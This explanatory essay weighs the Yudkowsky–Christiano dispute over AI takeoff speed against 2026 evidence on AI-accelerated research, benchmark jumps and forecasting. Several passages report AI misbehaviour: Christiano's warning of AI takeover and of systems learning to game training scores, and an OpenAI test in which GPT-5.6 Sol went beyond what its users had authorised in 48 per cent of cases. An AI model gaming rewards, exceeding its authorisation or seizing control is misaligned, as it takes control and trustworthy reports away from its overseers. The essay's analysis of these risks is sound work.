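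He also points to the huge difference between a feedback factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The difference takes many rounds to appear. After 100 rounds, the total gains are about 96 and 106 times the first gain, and after 10,000 they are about 1,000 and 22 million times the first gain. So even here, whether anybody has time to notice depends on how long a round lasts. Yudkowsky thinks going from mediocre to great self-improvement might take a month, or possibly an hour.

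Gradual progress can also be fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander writes that the face of Mount Everest is continuous but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The model he is discussing, by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The usual labels obscure this. AI Impacts cites Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. On that scale, Christiano's "slow" takeoff is moderate, and so is one lasting Yudkowsky's full year.

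### Where the two sides part

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most directly about the returns to AI-driven research. A more intelligent AI should find the next improvement more easily, but the easiest improvements will already be gone, and nobody can tell from first principles which effect is stronger. Christiano also expects research to be much faster well before AI can do all of it. This follows if AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. A project that takes people 100 days would then take 50 days when AI can do half of it, 10 days at 90 per cent, and one day at 99 per cent.

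Alexander considers two replies that Yudkowsky could make. The first is that an AI may have to be general enough to do all the work in groundbreaking research before it can do most of it. Alexander doubts this, because interns do much of the work in some laboratories and still need a professor for the hardest problems. The second is that AI may pass through the intermediate stages in days. He doubts this too, because early coding assistants probably made AI research a little easier and superintelligence did not follow a few days later.

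Another disagreement is whether other systems will be nearly as capable as the first very capable one when it appears. If they are, its owner will have rivals, and people will already have seen similar systems fail. One participant in the discussion under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* hopes that AIs will make mistakes researchers can learn from before any catastrophe, but says this hope assumes continuous progress and would mostly disappear without it. Yudkowsky expects the leading prototype to be far ahead of anything on the market, because turning research into products takes so long. Having several similar systems might not make the world safer, either. A commenter whom Alexander quotes thinks a smooth takeoff could be more frightening, because the situation would keep changing before anyone could carry out a plan.

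The remaining question from Arbital's definition is whether people would have time to respond. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that different answers to it explain much of the present disagreement about AI risk. She writes that many people who worry little about catastrophe now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Informed opinions can be closer than the debate makes them seem. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50 per cent, but both thought that even a 20 per cent chance called for serious planning.

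Christiano's recent statements show that someone who expects gradual progress can still be worried about AI. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Part of his reason, Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards AI for scoring well and not for wanting to help, and that AI systems are learning to game the scoring.

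A few days later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main short-term worry is that AI is automating AI development, and he sees very little chance of a transition that looks smooth. If superintelligence arrived that soon and world output then doubled within a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

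## What AI progress up to December 2026 shows about the dispute

### AI's contribution to AI research

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the returns to AI-driven research when AI did very little research. It now does a good deal, and the most thorough attempt to measure the effect comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

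METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

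METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

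If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, methods must contribute three units for the total to rise from two to four. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

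This is fairly good evidence for Christiano's prediction that research would become much faster well before AI could do all of it. Some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The result also supports Yudkowsky's premise that AI can improve the process that produces it. But one doubling does not show that each gain will cause a larger one. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this warning applies only if the acceleration compounds.

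Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. She reports that early in November 2026 Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. In an amended version on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The statement is a forecast, but it comes from people who have seen the redacted evidence.

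### Whether computing power would stop the loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine whether such a loop could sustain itself through software alone, with AI doing all the research on AI software and the number of chips fixed. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research. If *r* is above 1, this outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and progress accelerates.

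In the simplest version, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes about two months when *r* is 1.2 and more than two years when *r* is 0.8. Eth and Davidson thought *r* was probably above 1, though their evidence came from a few areas of past software progress and left a wide range of possible values.

The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A thousand AI researchers sharing one computing cluster may spend most of their time waiting for results. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, doubling the labour raises research output by only about 41 per cent. Progress would then accelerate only if *r* exceeded 2, and if *r* were 1.2, each doubling would take about a quarter longer than the last.

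In a stronger version of the objection, extra labour beyond some point can't make up for missing experiments at all. Defenders of the loop reply that capable AIs could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies. Their results suggested that it could do so readily in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of leading experiments.

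METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts somewhat against the stronger version, at least in the short term. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. And if the staff's estimate of a twelvefold speed-up is roughly right, a great deal of extra labour has so far only doubled progress. Computing power and other limits may already be slowing the loop considerably without stopping it.

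### Jumps in scores and jumps in ability

The most dramatic recent rise in a test score came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. At least two human testers finished each game the first time they saw it. When the test launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent.

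In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on an adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted that month.

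Part of the leap comes from the way the foundation calculates scores. For each level that an AI completes, it divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. It also stops an AI that uses more than five times the typical human number. Suppose an AI can complete every level and halves the actions it needs every two months:

| Month | Actions, compared with the human baseline | Score |
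|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 times as many | 0% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | about 6% |
| 4 | Twice as many | 25% |
| 6 | The same number | 100% |

The improvement is steady, but three-quarters of the score comes in the last two months. This can't explain the whole rise, since the models in March may have been unable to work out some levels at all. But it shows why a large increase in a score doesn't have to mean an equally large increase in ability.

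A model's score can also depend on the software around it. Before launch, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 surrounding software they had developed using three of the public games. Its score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of another game, but stayed at 0 in yet another. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that such software was a poor measure of general progress. The first result is still a little worrying in light of the argument about rapid gain, because a model that seemed unable to do a task became very good at it with no new training, much as Arbital warned that a capability overhang might produce abilities nobody had seen in testing.

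Other scores for the same model rose much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 per cent, up from 65.7 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model also took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, was impressed by Astra's ability to build a model of an unfamiliar game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the main unknown is how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

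ARC-AGI-3 was only about five months old when Astra was tested on it, too short a time to establish the earlier trend needed to call the rise in scores a discontinuity. Broader measures have longer records, and they show an acceleration more clearly than a sudden jump. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several measures began rising faster around the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in 2024. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

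Technology has sometimes advanced in jumps. AI Impacts searched for cases in which one invention produced more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 2020 had found ten solid ones, including the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in the 1980s. The researchers often started from suggestions of likely jumps, so their results don't show how common jumps are in technology generally. Whether an invention counts as a jump can also depend on the measure. The first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend for explosives in energy released per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

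So large discontinuities are possible but probably uncommon, which mildly favours the gradualists. It is weak evidence about AI in particular.

### Weaker systems came first, but not all of them are public

Christiano's prediction that weaker systems would precede very powerful ones has held up well so far. The newsletter Understanding AI reports the length of programming tasks that successive models could do, measured by how long the tasks take a person. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours in February 2026. The length doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and people were using each model before the next arrived.

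Investors also had the reason Christiano described for funding weaker systems. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. But he also notes that AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment. The lack of large effects so far fits Yudkowsky's warning that the economy might give little sign of what was coming, though Christiano could still be right if those effects arrive before the most powerful systems do.

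The public series also leaves out the strongest models, because leading companies have unreleased models that are more capable than anything they sell. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could conclude that capability stepped up once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Outsiders may therefore see a warning only after the company has moved on to a stronger system. The leading prototype is ahead of the market, as Yudkowsky expected, but this doesn't establish the very large gap he had in mind.

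Some of the knowledge spreads quickly, as Hanson expected. Tufa Labs, a small group, won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 per cent, and Faisal reports that all the winning programs are open source and can run offline. But competitors built them for this kind of test, so copying one would not give a rival a general-purpose model as capable as Astra.

Current models also remain uneven. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers.

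The team built the exam from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so its results overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, models from the same companies have solved famous problems in mathematics and can miscount mugs. An AI's abilities don't all improve together, which counts against the simplest picture of general intelligence arriving all at once. This is less reassuring about safety, because an AI could be unreliable at reading pictures and still be very good at AI research or at breaking into computers.

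### Surprise and time to respond

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, Todd estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had passed 50 per cent by the end of 2025. In both cases, he had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters.

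Forecasts were further off for original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026, and Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checkable proof of a more general version.

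Todd attributes his forecasting errors partly to misjudging growth by a constant factor. With such growth, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same size of step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. He had also been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

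Shorter-term forecasts have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI compared a survey's median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. For FrontierMath, the prediction was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where respondents expected 62 per cent and models reached 82. So people can predict some progress a year or less ahead, though they may underestimate an ability that matters a great deal for safety.

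Arbital's definition is about whether people can respond, not whether they are surprised. A mathematician who expected 32 per cent and saw 94 was badly wrong about the pace, but may have had nothing urgent to do about it. A security team that correctly predicted a new hacking ability might still need longer to repair its systems than an attacker needs to use that ability. Todd's review is strong evidence that people misjudge the speed of AI progress, but only indirect evidence that they can't keep up with it. Wrong forecasts make late responses more likely because people tend to time their preparations by when they expect to need them.

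Developers can still respond to at least some problems between one model and the next. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its users had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But people already knew what to test for, as they did with the failures that Claude repaired in other models.

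Recognising a broader change took longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review almost four months after that date. If the length of tasks that models can do kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. At the same rate, if a safeguard took a year to design, agree on and install, models would by then be able to do tasks about six times as long as those its designers had in mind.
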